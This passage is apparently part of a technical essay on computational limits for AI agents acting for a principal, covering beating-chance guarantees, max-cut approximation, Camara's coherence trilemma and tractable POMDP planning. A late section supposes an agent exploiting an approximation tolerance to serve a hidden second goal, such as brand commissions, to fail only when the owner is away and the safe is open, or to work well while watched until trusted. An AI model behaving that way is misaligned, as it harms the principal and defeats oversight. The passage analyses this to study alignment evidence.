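After enough draws, the robot can expect to find a setting that satisfies several hundred more than half of the wishes, and the number of draws it needs doesn't grow with the length of the list. If the best setting satisfies 990,000 wishes, an advantage of 500 over half gives a score of 500/490,000, or about 0.001. With a hundred times as many wishes, the corresponding advantage is 5,000 out of 100 million, and the score is ten times smaller.

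So an efficient agent can meet the standard "do better than a coin" here, and a coin does not meet it. But the standard gets weaker as the owner's list grows, and an efficient agent can't achieve any fixed score above 0 on long enough lists.

### Matching a coin without tossing one

The bet on X, where the right prediction depends on whether a formula is satisfiable, is harder than the lamp problem. To do at least as well as a coin flip on every bet, a robot that doesn't use randomness must always be right, and no efficient robot can be unless P equals NP.

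An efficient robot that uses randomness cannot beat chance by any fixed margin either. Suppose it wins every such bet with probability at least 0.51, for a score of about 0.02. We can ask it about the same formula 100,000 times, with fresh randomness each time, and take the majority answer. By a standard bound, the majority is wrong with probability less than one in a hundred million. An efficient robot with this small advantage would thus give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

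Dagum and Luby's theorem sets the same limit on beliefs. Unless P equals NP, no efficient agent estimating probabilities given evidence can guarantee a smaller additive error than an agent that always answers 1/2.

With the lamps, the robot could replace coin tosses with calculation because it could work out how well tossing coins would do from each point on. In the bet, the robot can easily work out how well a coin toss does, but it can't tell which of its two options is better.

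### Above-average policies

Lusena and colleagues prove a similar result for stationary policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone. They show that an efficient algorithm can always find a stationary policy worth at least the average of all the stationary policies for a POMDP if and only if P equals NP.

The proof uses the row of rooms with coloured levers. A stationary policy chooses up or down for each colour, and it gets the robot through every room exactly when those choices satisfy a 3SAT formula. This time the robot receives 1 for getting through and 0 for getting stuck, so every policy is worth either 0 or 1. If the formula is satisfiable, at least one policy is worth 1, so the average is above 0 and any policy that reaches it must be worth 1. With 50 colours and a single satisfying choice, the average is 2⁻⁵⁰, so an algorithm has to solve the formula even to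 guarantee about a quadrillionth of the optimum.

Yet a robot that picks up or down at random for each colour, and then sticks to its choices, has an expected reward exactly equal to the average. It succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so if it drew a new policy every second, it would take about 36 million years, on average, to succeed once.

Whether the criterion is trivial or infeasible therefore depends on its wording. If the expected value may include the robot's own random draw of a policy, the baseline meets the criterion by definition. If the policy the robot ends up following must be worth at least the average, no efficient agent can guarantee this unless P equals NP. Even an efficient robot whose policy is at least average in only one attempt out of a hundred would give an efficient randomized algorithm for 3SAT, because we could let the robot draw a few thousand policies and test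 each one.

Acting at random can also mean tossing a coin at every lever instead of once for each colour. A robot that does this fails in a room only if all three tosses come out wrong, so it gets through 100 rooms with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. In the example with one satisfying choice, this is almost two billion times better than drawing a policy at random. A principal who wants an agent to beat chance therefore has to specify whether the baseline is a random policy or a new coin toss at every lever.

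The result depends on the robot's lack of memory. If the robot has a clock, its policy has a separate entry for each observation at each time, and it uses each entry at most once. The average value of all such policies therefore equals the value of tossing a coin at every step, which an efficient algorithm can compute from the POMDP's tables. The algorithm can then fix the entries one by one, as the robot did with the lamps, without lowering the average. So an efficient agent with a clock can always find a policy at least as good as the average.

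Beating chance may be worth very little. In the empty house with 100 possible wishes and 10,000 guests, random switch settings satisfy each guest with probability 7/8, and all of them with probability about 10⁻⁵⁸⁰. Fixing the switches one by one satisfies at least 88 of the 100 wishes, which raises the chance of success to at least about 10⁻⁵⁵⁵. The robot beats chance by a factor of more than 10²⁴, but success is still so unlikely that the owner will never notice the improvement. Since the baseline is almost 0, the score nearly equals the ratio V/OPT, and efficient agents can't guarantee any fixed ratio in this problem.

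### Two rooms for the party

Some problems let an efficient agent beat chance by a wide margin. Suppose the host of the dinner party now invites everyone, but has two rooms and wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. This is the maximum cut problem. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half of these pairs on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the optimum.

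Their algorithm first gives each guest an arrow of length 1 in a many-dimensional space, instead of a room. Each quarrelling pair adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to a total, where θ is the angle between their arrows. This is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming, an efficient method, finds arrows that bring the total as close to its maximum as one likes. The maximum is at least OPT, because any assignment of guests to rooms can be represented with two opposite arrows, one for each room.

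The algorithm then cuts the space in half with a random slice through the point where the arrows start, and sends the guests on each side to a different room. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/180°. At 90°, this probability and the pair's contribution are both 0.5. The probability is smallest relative to the contribution near 134°, where the probability is 0.744 and the contribution is 0.847, a ratio of 0.878. So the expected number of separated pairs is at least 0.878 times the total, and so at least about 0.878 × OPT.

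The guarantee's advantage over chance depends on the share of pairs that the best arrangement separates. The table shows the guarantee for different shares.

| Best possible share | Guaranteed share | Chance | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.790 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.615 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.527 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.55 | 0.483 | 0.5 | below 0 |

When the best arrangement separates fewer than about 57% of the pairs, 0.878 of the optimum is less than a coin toss achieves. Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth showed in 2004 that an efficient algorithm can still beat chance in this range. If the optimum is 1/2 + δ, their algorithm guarantees an advantage of δ/log(1/δ), up to a constant factor. This gives a score of about 1/log(1/δ), which shrinks very slowly towards 0 as δ does. A principal could therefore demand a fixed score on this class if the optimum is well above chance,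 but this algorithm doesn't guarantee a fixed score for every party.

### What makes chance hard to beat

Researchers call a type of constraint approximation resistant if no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to beat random choice by a fixed margin, even when some setting of the variables satisfies nearly all the constraints. If m of the 2^k settings of k yes-or-no variables satisfy a constraint, a random setting satisfies it with probability m/2^k. *A Characterization of Approximation Resistance for Even k-Partite CSPs* (2013) calls it remarkable that this "completely mindless" random method is optimal for 3SAT and parity equations.

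The classification is complete for constraints on two or three variables. Austrin and Mossel (2008), in *Approximation Resistant Predicates From Pairwise Independence*, report that constraints on two variables are never resistant, which is consistent with the two-room example. A constraint on three variables is resistant exactly when a parity equation implies it. The clause "x or y or z" is resistant because if an odd number of the three variables are true, at least one is.

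Suppose instead that the host has a list of trios and wants no trio to end up all in one room. Neither an odd nor an even number of guests in the first room guarantees that a trio is split, because the odd number may be three and the even number may be zero. This means an efficient agent can beat chance. Splitting a trio always separates exactly two of its three pairs, and keeping it together separates none, so the number of separated pairs is twice the number of split trios. The algorithm of Goemans and Williamson therefore guarantees 0.878 of the largest possible number of split trios, while chance splits 3/4 of all the trios.

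This algorithm gets no useful information from parity constraints because its arrows encode only relations between pairs. An odd number of three lamps are on in four possible settings. Across those four, any two of the lamps are both on once, both off once, and different twice, which are the proportions expected from two independent fair coins. Austrin and Mossel generalize this to longer constraints, showing that a constraint is resistant if some lottery over the settings that satisfy it makes every pair of variables look like two independent fair coins. Very strict constraints can be easier to beat chance on. *A Characterization of Approximation Resistance* (2013) cites a theorem by Gustav Hast that an efficient algorithm can beat chance whenever at most k − 1 settings satisfy a constraint on k variables. For instance, if the owner wants four particular lamps all on, a random setting satisfies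 her one time in sixteen, and a robot can do better across a long list of such wishes.

Austrin and Mossel's test assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which each link has a rule by which the colour of one end determines the colour of the other. The conjecture is that for every ε above 0, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from those where none obeys more than ε. If true, the conjecture would also make 0.878 the best possible guarantee for the two rooms.

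Fei and colleagues prove a related conjecture in which the colour of one end leaves up to four options for the other. One consequence concerns the original dinner party, where the host may not invite both members of a quarrelling pair. Even if the list can be divided into eight parties without quarrels, so that at least one includes an eighth of the list or more, it is NP-hard to find a party without quarrels that includes 1% of the list, or any other fixed share.

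On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but that apparently no human had understood it yet. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found proofs in the release that the best known guarantees for maximum cut and all constraint problems are optimal, without using the conjecture. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed. By 23 October, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of sign errors, and mathematicians had not fully confirmed the results. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded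 Degree Graphs* (2026) still treats Unique Games as a conjecture. If the new proofs hold up, no efficient host can guarantee more than 0.878 of the optimum with two rooms unless P equals NP. Fei and colleagues list 16/17, or about 0.94, as the best known limit.

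## Does an agent that earns near-optimal value still act as an expected-utility maximizer for its principal?

An agent that reaches OPT on every problem earns as much for its principal as any agent could. Its choices also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so an observer could work out the principal's preferences from them. But an efficient agent that always earns a good fraction of OPT may have to violate the axioms. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara proves that, for many utility functions, an efficient agent whose choices satisfy the axioms can't guarantee any fixed fraction of OPT, however small, while one that is allowed to violate them can guarantee half.

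### Many linked decisions

Camara's decision-maker faces n decisions at once, each with a short list of lotteries, and can choose any combination of them. With 40 decisions and two options each, there are 80 lotteries but 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. The decisions can't always be made separately, because the same chance events may affect many of them and utility depends on all n results together.

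*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier paper on the same problem, uses the example of an insurer that accepts or rejects a contract from each of n clients. Each contract's payment to the insurer depends on events such as wildfires or mortgage defaults. The insurer's utility is log(β + total payments), where β is a positive constant. Let β be 1, so that utility is 0 when the insurer earns nothing, and suppose that no contract loses money.

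This firm is risk-averse. With natural logarithms, a payment of 1 raises its utility by log 2, or about 0.69, if nothing else pays in the same event. A second payment of 1 in that event adds only log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The firm therefore does better with contracts that pay in different events, and it can't tell what one contract is worth without considering the others.

Maximizing this utility exactly is NP-hard, because the problem of the host who wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible using two rooms can be converted into it. Each guest becomes a client who offers a left contract and a right contract, and the firm must take one of them. Each quarrelling pair becomes a left event and a right event, and all these events are equally likely. A guest's left contract pays 1 in the left event of every pair that includes the guest, and the right contract pays 1 in the right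 event of each of those pairs.

If the firm takes different contracts from the two members of a pair, it receives 1 in each of that pair's events, and the two utilities add up to 2 × log 2, or about 1.39. If it takes the same contract from both, it receives 2 in one event and nothing in the other, and the utilities add up to log 3, or about 1.10. So the portfolio with the highest expected utility separates the most pairs, and finding it solves the maximum cut problem.

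Camara proves that every symmetric utility function is hard to maximize in this way unless it is additively separable, assuming only that P ≠ NP. A function is symmetric if swapping the payments from two clients makes no difference. It is additively separable if it has the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

A decision-maker with an additively separable utility function loses nothing by making each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. But a firm that cares only about total payments has such a function only if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it values every extra dollar equally.

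Without symmetry, an efficient decision-maker can handle some links between choices. In one of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and what to buy. Whether she wants snow boots depends on the city, but not on whether she also buys a swimsuit. She can work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities.

We can measure how many links a utility function has by drawing a graph with one point for each decision. We join two points unless utility is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the first decision and a part that doesn't depend on the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of points, all joined to one another, that we can get by deleting points and merging joined ones. It is 2 for the person choosing a city, however many things she might buy, and n for the insurer. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if this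 number grows no faster than log n. He shows that efficient algorithms can maximize such functions if they can use a hint that depends only on n.

Camara's proof that no other utility functions allow this relies on a version of the exponential-time hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Any algorithm that solves 3SAT in less than exponential time would refute it. The insurer's case doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because the insurer's utility is symmetric.

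### Coherent or near-optimal

A choice rule determines what a decision-maker picks from every possible menu. The rule is coherent if, for some continuous utility function u, it always picks an option with the highest expected u. This u doesn't have to be the utility that the decision-maker wants to maximize. For example, an insurer with logarithmic utility might treat each client separately and always take the contract with the higher average payment. Its choice rule is still coherent, because a risk-neutral firm would choose the same way.

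Efficiency and coherence are properties of a whole rule. For any single menu, a program can simply store the best answer.

Camara's theorem covers utility functions that are symmetric and strictly increasing and have diminishing returns, meaning that an improvement adds less utility when the outcome is already better. The utility of n payments of 1 must also grow no faster than n^(1−γ) for some γ above 0. The logarithm and the square root both meet these conditions. For these functions, the fraction of OPT that any efficient coherent rule can guarantee falls to 0 as n grows, while some efficient rule that isn't coherent guarantees half of OPT. Camara calls this a trilemma, because a rule can have any two of efficiency, coherence and a guaranteed fraction of OPT, but not all three.

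The proof starts from the utility function u that an efficient coherent rule maximizes. Since the rule is efficient, the graph of u has few links, so it contains a large group of decisions with no links among them. Within that group, the rule makes each decision separately. We can then offer the rule options that look good separately but combine badly.

For example, suppose the insurer has 98 clients and there are 100 equally likely events. Every client offers a choice of two contracts. The bunched contract pays 1 in events 99 and 100, whichever client offers it. The spread contract pays 1 in a single event, which is event 1 for the first client, event 2 for the second, and so on. A firm that considers each client separately takes the bunched contract every time, because it pays with probability 2% instead of 1%. The firm then receives 98 with probability 2% and nothing otherwise, for an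 expected utility of

0.02 × log 99 ≈ 0.092.

With 98 spread contracts, in 98 of the 100 events the firm would receive a payoff of 1, for an expected utility of about 0.679. The best portfolio has two bunched contracts and 96 spread ones, and is worth about 0.687. The coherent firm therefore earns 13% of OPT. With a million events and almost as many clients, it would earn about 0.004% of OPT.

A greedy rule does better. The firm goes through the clients one by one and takes whichever contract adds more to expected utility, given the contracts it already has and assuming all later clients pay nothing. For the first client, the bunched contract adds 0.0139 and the spread contract 0.0069. For the second, they add 0.0081 and 0.0069. For the third, the bunched contract adds only 0.0058, so the firm takes the spread contract from then on and ends up with the best portfolio.

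The greedy rule doesn't always find the best portfolio, but it always earns at least half of OPT. If the firm could add the best portfolio's contracts to its greedy portfolio, one client at a time, each would add no more than the firm gained from its greedy choice for the same client. The greedy rule could have taken that contract instead, and by diminishing returns the contract would have added at least as much then. Together, the extra contracts would therefore add at most the value of the greedy portfolio, so the combined portfolio would be worth at most twice the greedy one. It would also be worth at least OPT, because no contract loses money, so the greedy portfolio is worth at least half of OPT.

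The trilemma assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of questions that an efficient algorithm can answer with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the problem. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but much weaker than the exponential-time hypothesis. Under it, the trilemma applies even to agents whose designers spent unlimited time preparing them for problems of a known size. One step of the 2021 proof cites a theorem that needs the exponential-time hypothesis, but a weaker limit on the number of links is enough to make the guaranteed fraction fall to 0. Camara derived that weaker limit in 2020 from the assumption about P/poly.

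Like all ratios to OPT, these fractions depend on where utility is 0, which Camara fixes at the outcome where every payment is 0. But one of Camara's results holds wherever utility is set to 0. A firm with an efficient coherent rule can also run the greedy rule, compare the two portfolios, and keep the better one. The combined rule is efficient, never does worse than the coherent rule, and does strictly better on some menus. So for these utility functions, an efficient agent with coherent choices can always do better by giving up coherence.

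The proofs have not yet appeared in a journal. Camara lists the paper as a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* has asked him to revise and resubmit.

### A test that rejects the better servant

A principal who can't see how an agent works might check whether its choices are coherent, on the theory that a good agent has stable preferences that match her own. If the agent is coherent, its choices between pairs of complete portfolios are enough to determine its utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit.

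The greedy insurer fails this test. Suppose there are two equally likely events and two clients. The first client offers a choice between a contract that pays 1,000 in event 1 and one that pays 999 in event 2. The second offers only a contract that pays 1,000 in event 1. The greedy insurer takes the larger payment from the first client and then accepts the second client's contract. It receives 2,000 in event 1 and nothing in event 2, for an expected utility of about 3.80. Taking the 999 contract instead would have raised its expected utility to 6.91, so it earned 55% of OPT.

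Now a tester offers the firm just these two portfolios. The firm can easily evaluate both, and it picks the one worth 6.91. It has therefore rejected the portfolio it chose from the list of four, and no utility function produces that pattern. With only two clients, the firm could have compared all four portfolios. With 40 clients, it would have to compare a trillion. As the number of clients grows, an efficient firm can't both avoid such reversals on every menu and guarantee a fixed fraction of OPT.

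The firm that treats each client separately passes every test of this kind. The tester would conclude from its choices that it reliably serves a risk-neutral owner. But its actual owner is risk-averse, and the firm may earn her 13% of what she could have had.

The greedy firm could still be coherent on nearly every menu it meets in practice, but that would not satisfy the axioms, which require the best option every time. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus but takes a year on the rest. If the decision-maker stops it after a minute and settles for something worse, the result is quick on every menu and optimal on 99% of them, but it still violates the axioms. Camara concludes that critics of worst-case analysis should object to the definition of rationality rather than that of efficiency, and that economics needs other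 definitions of rationality.

### Almost satisfying the axioms

A more lenient tester could measure how badly an agent violates the axioms and accept small violations. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) shows what such a test could establish.

Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This version of the Allais paradox violates the expected-utility axioms because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with both probabilities divided by four. But the violation is small. According to a standard model of such choices, raising the 25% chance to 27% is enough to reverse the second preference and repair the violation.

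For their main theorem on choice under risk, Chambers and Echenique measure the utility of a lottery by an equivalent gamble between the best prize and the worst. If someone likes the lottery exactly as much as a 70% chance of the best prize and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. Under the usual axioms, a fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries has a utility halfway between theirs, and other mixtures follow the same rule. Chambers and Echenique allow an error of less than ε in this rule. They prove that some expected-utility function then matches the person's actual utility to within

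(k − 1) × ε

for any lottery with k possible prizes. We can build the lottery from sure prizes by mixing in one more prize at a time, which takes k − 1 steps, and each step adds an error of less than ε. With three prizes and ε = 0.01, the two utilities differ by less than 0.02. A second theorem starts from small violations of the independence axiom, which the Allais choices violate, and gives a weaker bound of m² × ε, where m is the number of prizes that could appear in any lottery.

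These theorems don't help the greedy insurer pass. They require a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, and a firm has no single ranking if it picks one portfolio from a set of four and a different one when offered only two of those four. If the firm also applied its greedy method to pairs of portfolios, it would have a ranking, but one that compares portfolios by the first client's contract and considers the second client only to break ties. The theorems also require continuity, which such a ranking lacks.

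The bounds are also weak when there are many possible outcomes. If each of 40 clients pays 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁰ possible lists of payments, and the first bound is useless for a lottery over all of them unless ε is below about one in a trillion. If only the total matters, there are just 41 outcomes, but ε = 0.01 still allows an error of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The expected-utility function in these theorems approximates the agent's own preferences, which may be nothing like the principal's. A nearly coherent agent comes close to maximizing some expected-utility function, and the insurer that treats each client separately maximizes one exactly. Camara's theorem is about exact coherence, so it leaves open whether an efficient agent could guarantee a fixed fraction of OPT with only small violations of coherence.

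### Close in value, far apart in choice

An agent can also come close to OPT with a policy that looks nothing like the optimal one. In work on intractable theories of the mind, the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Todd Wareham distinguish closeness in value from closeness in solution. If the host with two rooms moves every guest to the other room, the value doesn't change because the same pairs remain separated, even though every guest's assignment is different. Conversely, a robot that enters nine of the ten digits of a door code correctly is close to the solution but still can't open the door.

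The principal benefits when the agent's policy π earns close to the optimal value OPT, but no guarantee about V(π) ensures that the agent's choices resemble those of an optimal policy. An observer would need that resemblance to infer the agent's goal from its choices. If many different policies are within ε of OPT, something other than the principal's utility determines which one the agent follows. It may be chance, a bias in the search method, or another goal.

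### What a one percent tolerance permits

Suppose utility runs from 0, the loss of everything the principal cares about, to 1, and an additive guarantee requires the agent's expected utility to be within ε = 0.01 of the optimum. A policy that acts optimally with probability 0.995 and causes a total loss with probability 0.005 falls short of the optimum by at most 0.005, which is half of what the guarantee allows.

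If the guarantee applies to a whole year's work, the chance of a total loss is 0.5% a year. If it applies separately to each day's work, the robot can take a new 0.5% risk every day, and the chance of at least one total loss in a year is

1 − 0.995³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The guarantee limits how probable failures are, but the robot can choose the situations in which it fails. For example, it could do everything perfectly except when its owner is abroad and has left the safe open, as long as the probability of that situation is at most 0.005.

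An agent can also use the tolerance to pursue a second goal without causing a disaster. Suppose the robot buys 1,000 household items over a year, each available from brand A or brand B. The brands are so similar that choosing the worse one every time would lower the owner's utility by only 0.01. If the robot's manufacturer earns a commission on brand A, the robot can buy brand A every time and maximize the commission while lowering the owner's utility by at most 0.01. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of brands meet the guarantee, so her utility has no influence on which one the robot picks. Under exact maximization, the commission could affect the choice only when both brands gave the owner exactly the same utility.

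Such an agent can be perfectly coherent. Let U be the owner's utility and W the second goal, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent maximizes the expected value of

U + 0.01 × W.

The agent's policy must have at least as high an expected total as the policy that is best for the owner, and it can gain at most 0.01 from the second term, so its expected U is at least OPT − 0.01. On problems easy enough to solve exactly, this agent would pass tests for both coherent choices and near-optimal value. The greedy insurer has no second goal but fails the test for coherence.

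On hard problems the tolerance has to be much larger. If the owner of the insurance firm can demand only half of OPT, an agent that happens to find an excellent portfolio can give up nearly half of the portfolio's value to benefit someone else and still meet the same standard as the greedy rule. A guarantee loose enough for an honest, efficient agent to meet therefore also lets a dishonest agent divert much of the value.

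### Is a near-optimal agent trying to serve its principal?

Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Nobody can directly observe whether an AI is trying, so it would be convenient if earning near-optimal value could serve as a proxy for that.

One argument for this is that a motive matters to the principal mainly through its effects. If she has named a loss she wouldn't mind, and the agent never exceeds it, she has little reason to care why the loss occurs. The loss from the robot that favours brand A is at most 0.01, and she might accept a larger one from a loyal but careless robot.

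An agent is also unlikely to reach near-optimal value by accident. Suppose a good policy depends on 20 independent yes-or-no facts about the owner's wishes, and getting any of them wrong loses more than ε in value. A policy chosen without regard to her wishes would be near-optimal about one time in a million. If an agent succeeds for many owners with different wishes, it must be using what it learns about each owner to choose its actions, which is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by trying to serve someone.

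An employee who plans to steal from a firm has good reason to work well until the owner trusts him with the keys. If loyal and disloyal agents are equally likely to perform well while someone is watching, good performance is no evidence of which kind an agent is. A principal who thought there was a 10% chance of disloyalty before watching a year of excellent work should still think the chance is 10% afterwards.

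Falling short of OPT is equally poor evidence that an agent isn't trying to maximize its principal's expected utility. The greedy insurer may use all its computing time on its owner's behalf and still earn 55% of OPT. A robot that has to bet on whether a formula is satisfiable may lose because nobody could have found the answer in time.

The pattern of an agent's losses can be better evidence of its motives than their total. If a robot has no reason to prefer either brand and picks at random, it will buy brand A about 500 times in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. A robot that buys brand A all 1,000 times is clearly not picking at random, though it may just take whatever is first on the shelf. The owner could rearrange the shelf to find out. But her loss may be well below 0.01 in both cases, so a test based only on V(π) would never give her a reason to do so.

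Near-optimality is a reasonable substitute for trying to serve the principal only if the tolerance is small by the principal's own measure and the guarantee also holds in rare situations and when nobody is watching. Under those conditions, even a disloyal agent could do little harm. When efficient agents can guarantee only half of the optimal value, meeting that guarantee is very weak evidence that an agent is trying to serve its principal.

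## Do worst-case results bind an agent in the world it actually faces?

No single decision problem is NP-hard. In the bet on X, whatever the formula, either the program that always predicts 1 or the program that always predicts 0 is right. A hardness theorem rules out an efficient method that succeeds on every problem in an infinite class, and an agent that serves one household will meet only a few of those problems. Lusena and colleagues accept this limit on their own theorems and suggest that testing may be the most appropriate way to find out how good a planning algorithm is, at least if the answer is needed in reasonable time.

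But unless P equals NP, every efficient method for an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs, as van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) note in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. If an efficient method failed on only a thousand inputs, a designer could store the right answers to those in a table, and the patched method would be efficient and always right.

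The hard POMDPs in the proofs may never arise in practice. They encode logical formulas as rows of levers or lists of guests' wishes, and few real households have that structure. A critic can therefore accept every theorem and still deny that any of them matters to a household robot. But to guarantee that the robot's problems are easier, the critic has to name a feature that they have and the hard ones lack, and show that an efficient method can exploit it.

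### Beliefs that are easy to compute

For Bayesian networks, the best-known feature of this kind is low treewidth. To find the treewidth, we sort the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. For each variable, at least one group must contain both the variable and all its parents, and the groups that contain the variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one. If the temperature in each room along a corridor depends only on the temperature in the room before it, groups of two are enough, and the treewidth is 1.

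An inference algorithm can work through such a tree group by group, with one table for each group. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, give the time for finding the most probable explanation as proportional to

c^w × n,

where n is the number of variables, c the number of values each can take and w the treewidth. The result is exact. For polytrees, Chavez and Cooper report that exact methods take time proportional to n.

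A larger exponent can make the computation impractical. Suppose yes-or-no damp sensors cover a floor in a square grid, and each reading depends on those of its neighbours. The treewidth is about the number of sensors along one side. A 30 by 30 grid takes about a trillion steps, or about a quarter of an hour at a billion steps a second. A 60 by 60 grid has four times as many sensors but would take more than 100,000 years at the same speed.

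A network can also be easy because nothing in it is nearly certain. In the hard network for the bet on X, the tables for "and" and "or" contain only 0s and 1s, so a single observation can have a probability of one in two million. If every entry in every table is at least 0.1, a single observation has a probability of at least 0.1, and three observations together have a probability of at least 0.001. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *AN OPTIMAL APPROXIMATION ALGORITHM FOR BAYESIAN-INFERENCE*, prove that a refined form of likelihood weighting is fast on all networks without extreme probabilities, provided the agent has observed only a few variables. With 20 observations, the lower bound on their joint probability is 10⁻²⁰, and the guarantee is of little use. A deterministic version of the algorithm takes time 2^((log n)^d), where d grows with the depth of the network.

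Dense connections don't always make inference hard either. If a variable has 1,000 parents, the treewidth is at least 1,000, but the parents' separate influences may average out. *Inference in Multilayer Networks via Large Deviation Bounds* uses this effect to compute upper and lower bounds on probabilities, and proves that the bounds converge as the number of parents grows. Dagum and Chavez define another class of networks by the strength of the dependencies between variables. Approximate inference takes polynomial time on this class, although exact inference is still NP-hard.

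### Plans that are easy to find

Planning is difficult because the agent may end up with many different beliefs. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko limited the number of beliefs in 1996 by assuming that each observation is compatible with at most m states. If m is 2, the agent's belief after any history is a single number between 0 and 1. A planner can round it to the nearest thousandth and needs to consider only 1,001 beliefs for each observation.

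This class includes some assistance games. Suppose the robot sees everything except θ, θ has m possible values, and the human responds in a fixed way to θ and to what the robot can also see. Then at most m states look alike, and for any fixed m an efficient algorithm can come within a chosen additive error of OPT. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, 2022) similarly regard planning as straightforward when the hidden part of the state has constant size and never changes. With two possible environments, computing OPT to any requested number of digits is NP-hard, but coming within 1% of the available utility is easy.

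The method quickly becomes impractical as m grows. With 20 possible values of θ, rounding to thousandths leaves about 10⁴⁰ beliefs for each observation. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues faced more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

A more general measure, the covering number, considers only beliefs that can arise. It is the smallest number of balls of a fixed size that contain them all. In the fruit problem, the robot's belief depends only on how many more times the owner has said "apples" than "oranges". Twenty questions can produce about a million sequences of answers, but the probability of apples always lies in one of five intervals of width 0.02: near 0, around 0.14, 0.6 or 0.93, or near 1. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, prove that planning to a fixed accuracy takes time polynomial in the covering number of the reachable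 beliefs. They list features that keep this number low, including state variables that the agent can see and beliefs that rule out most states. In tests on several small benchmark problems, *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* found that the covering number predicts difficulty far better than the number of states does.

Hsu and colleagues show that near-optimal planning is still NP-hard even if the beliefs that arise under an optimal policy have a small covering number, when other reachable beliefs don't. The planner doesn't know in advance which beliefs an optimal policy would lead to.

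Golowich and colleagues instead assume that observations are informative. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the current state, the distributions of observations they predict are at least γ times as far apart as b and b′. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A sensor that shows the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, satisfies this with γ = 1/2.

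The condition covers all beliefs, and it would be too weak if it covered only pairs of states. Suppose a robot sees one of two lamps at each step, chosen at random. Any two states of the lamps then give different probabilities of observations. But all observations are equally likely if the lamps are both on or both off with equal probability, and also if exactly one is on, with equal probability of either. One look therefore tells the robot nothing about whether the lamps match. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can still take exponential time under the pairwise condition, if the exponential-time hypothesis is true.

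Under the full condition, the agent can forget the distant past. If it starts from a uniform belief and updates on the last t steps alone, the expected distance from its correct belief is at most

(1 − γ⁴)^t × S,

where S is the number of states, leaving out a constant factor in the exponent. A policy that uses only a short window of recent history is then close to optimal. The planning algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

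This is still not a practical method for a real robot. With 100 states and γ = 1/2, the window has to be about 143 steps long to bring the expected distance below 0.01. With two actions and 100 observations, a window of that length has about 10³²⁹ possible histories. Golowich and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm has the same guarantee if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. The proof that OpenAI announced in October 2026 would refute that hypothesis. If the proof is correct, this lower bound loses its support, and a polynomial-time algorithm might achieve the guarantee.

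*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens the condition further, to ρ-decodability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Every γ-observable POMDP is decodable with ρ = γ²/9. If at most m states can produce any given observation, the POMDP is decodable with ρ = 1/m, because the agent can guess at random among those states.

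Their planner makes such a guess at every step. With ρ = 1/2, the chance that all of the last 20 guesses were wrong is less than one in a million. If the agent knew which guess was the latest correct one, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. Since it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for each possibility and rounds these probabilities to a grid. The agent's exact belief may depend on its entire history, but this summary is enough for planning.

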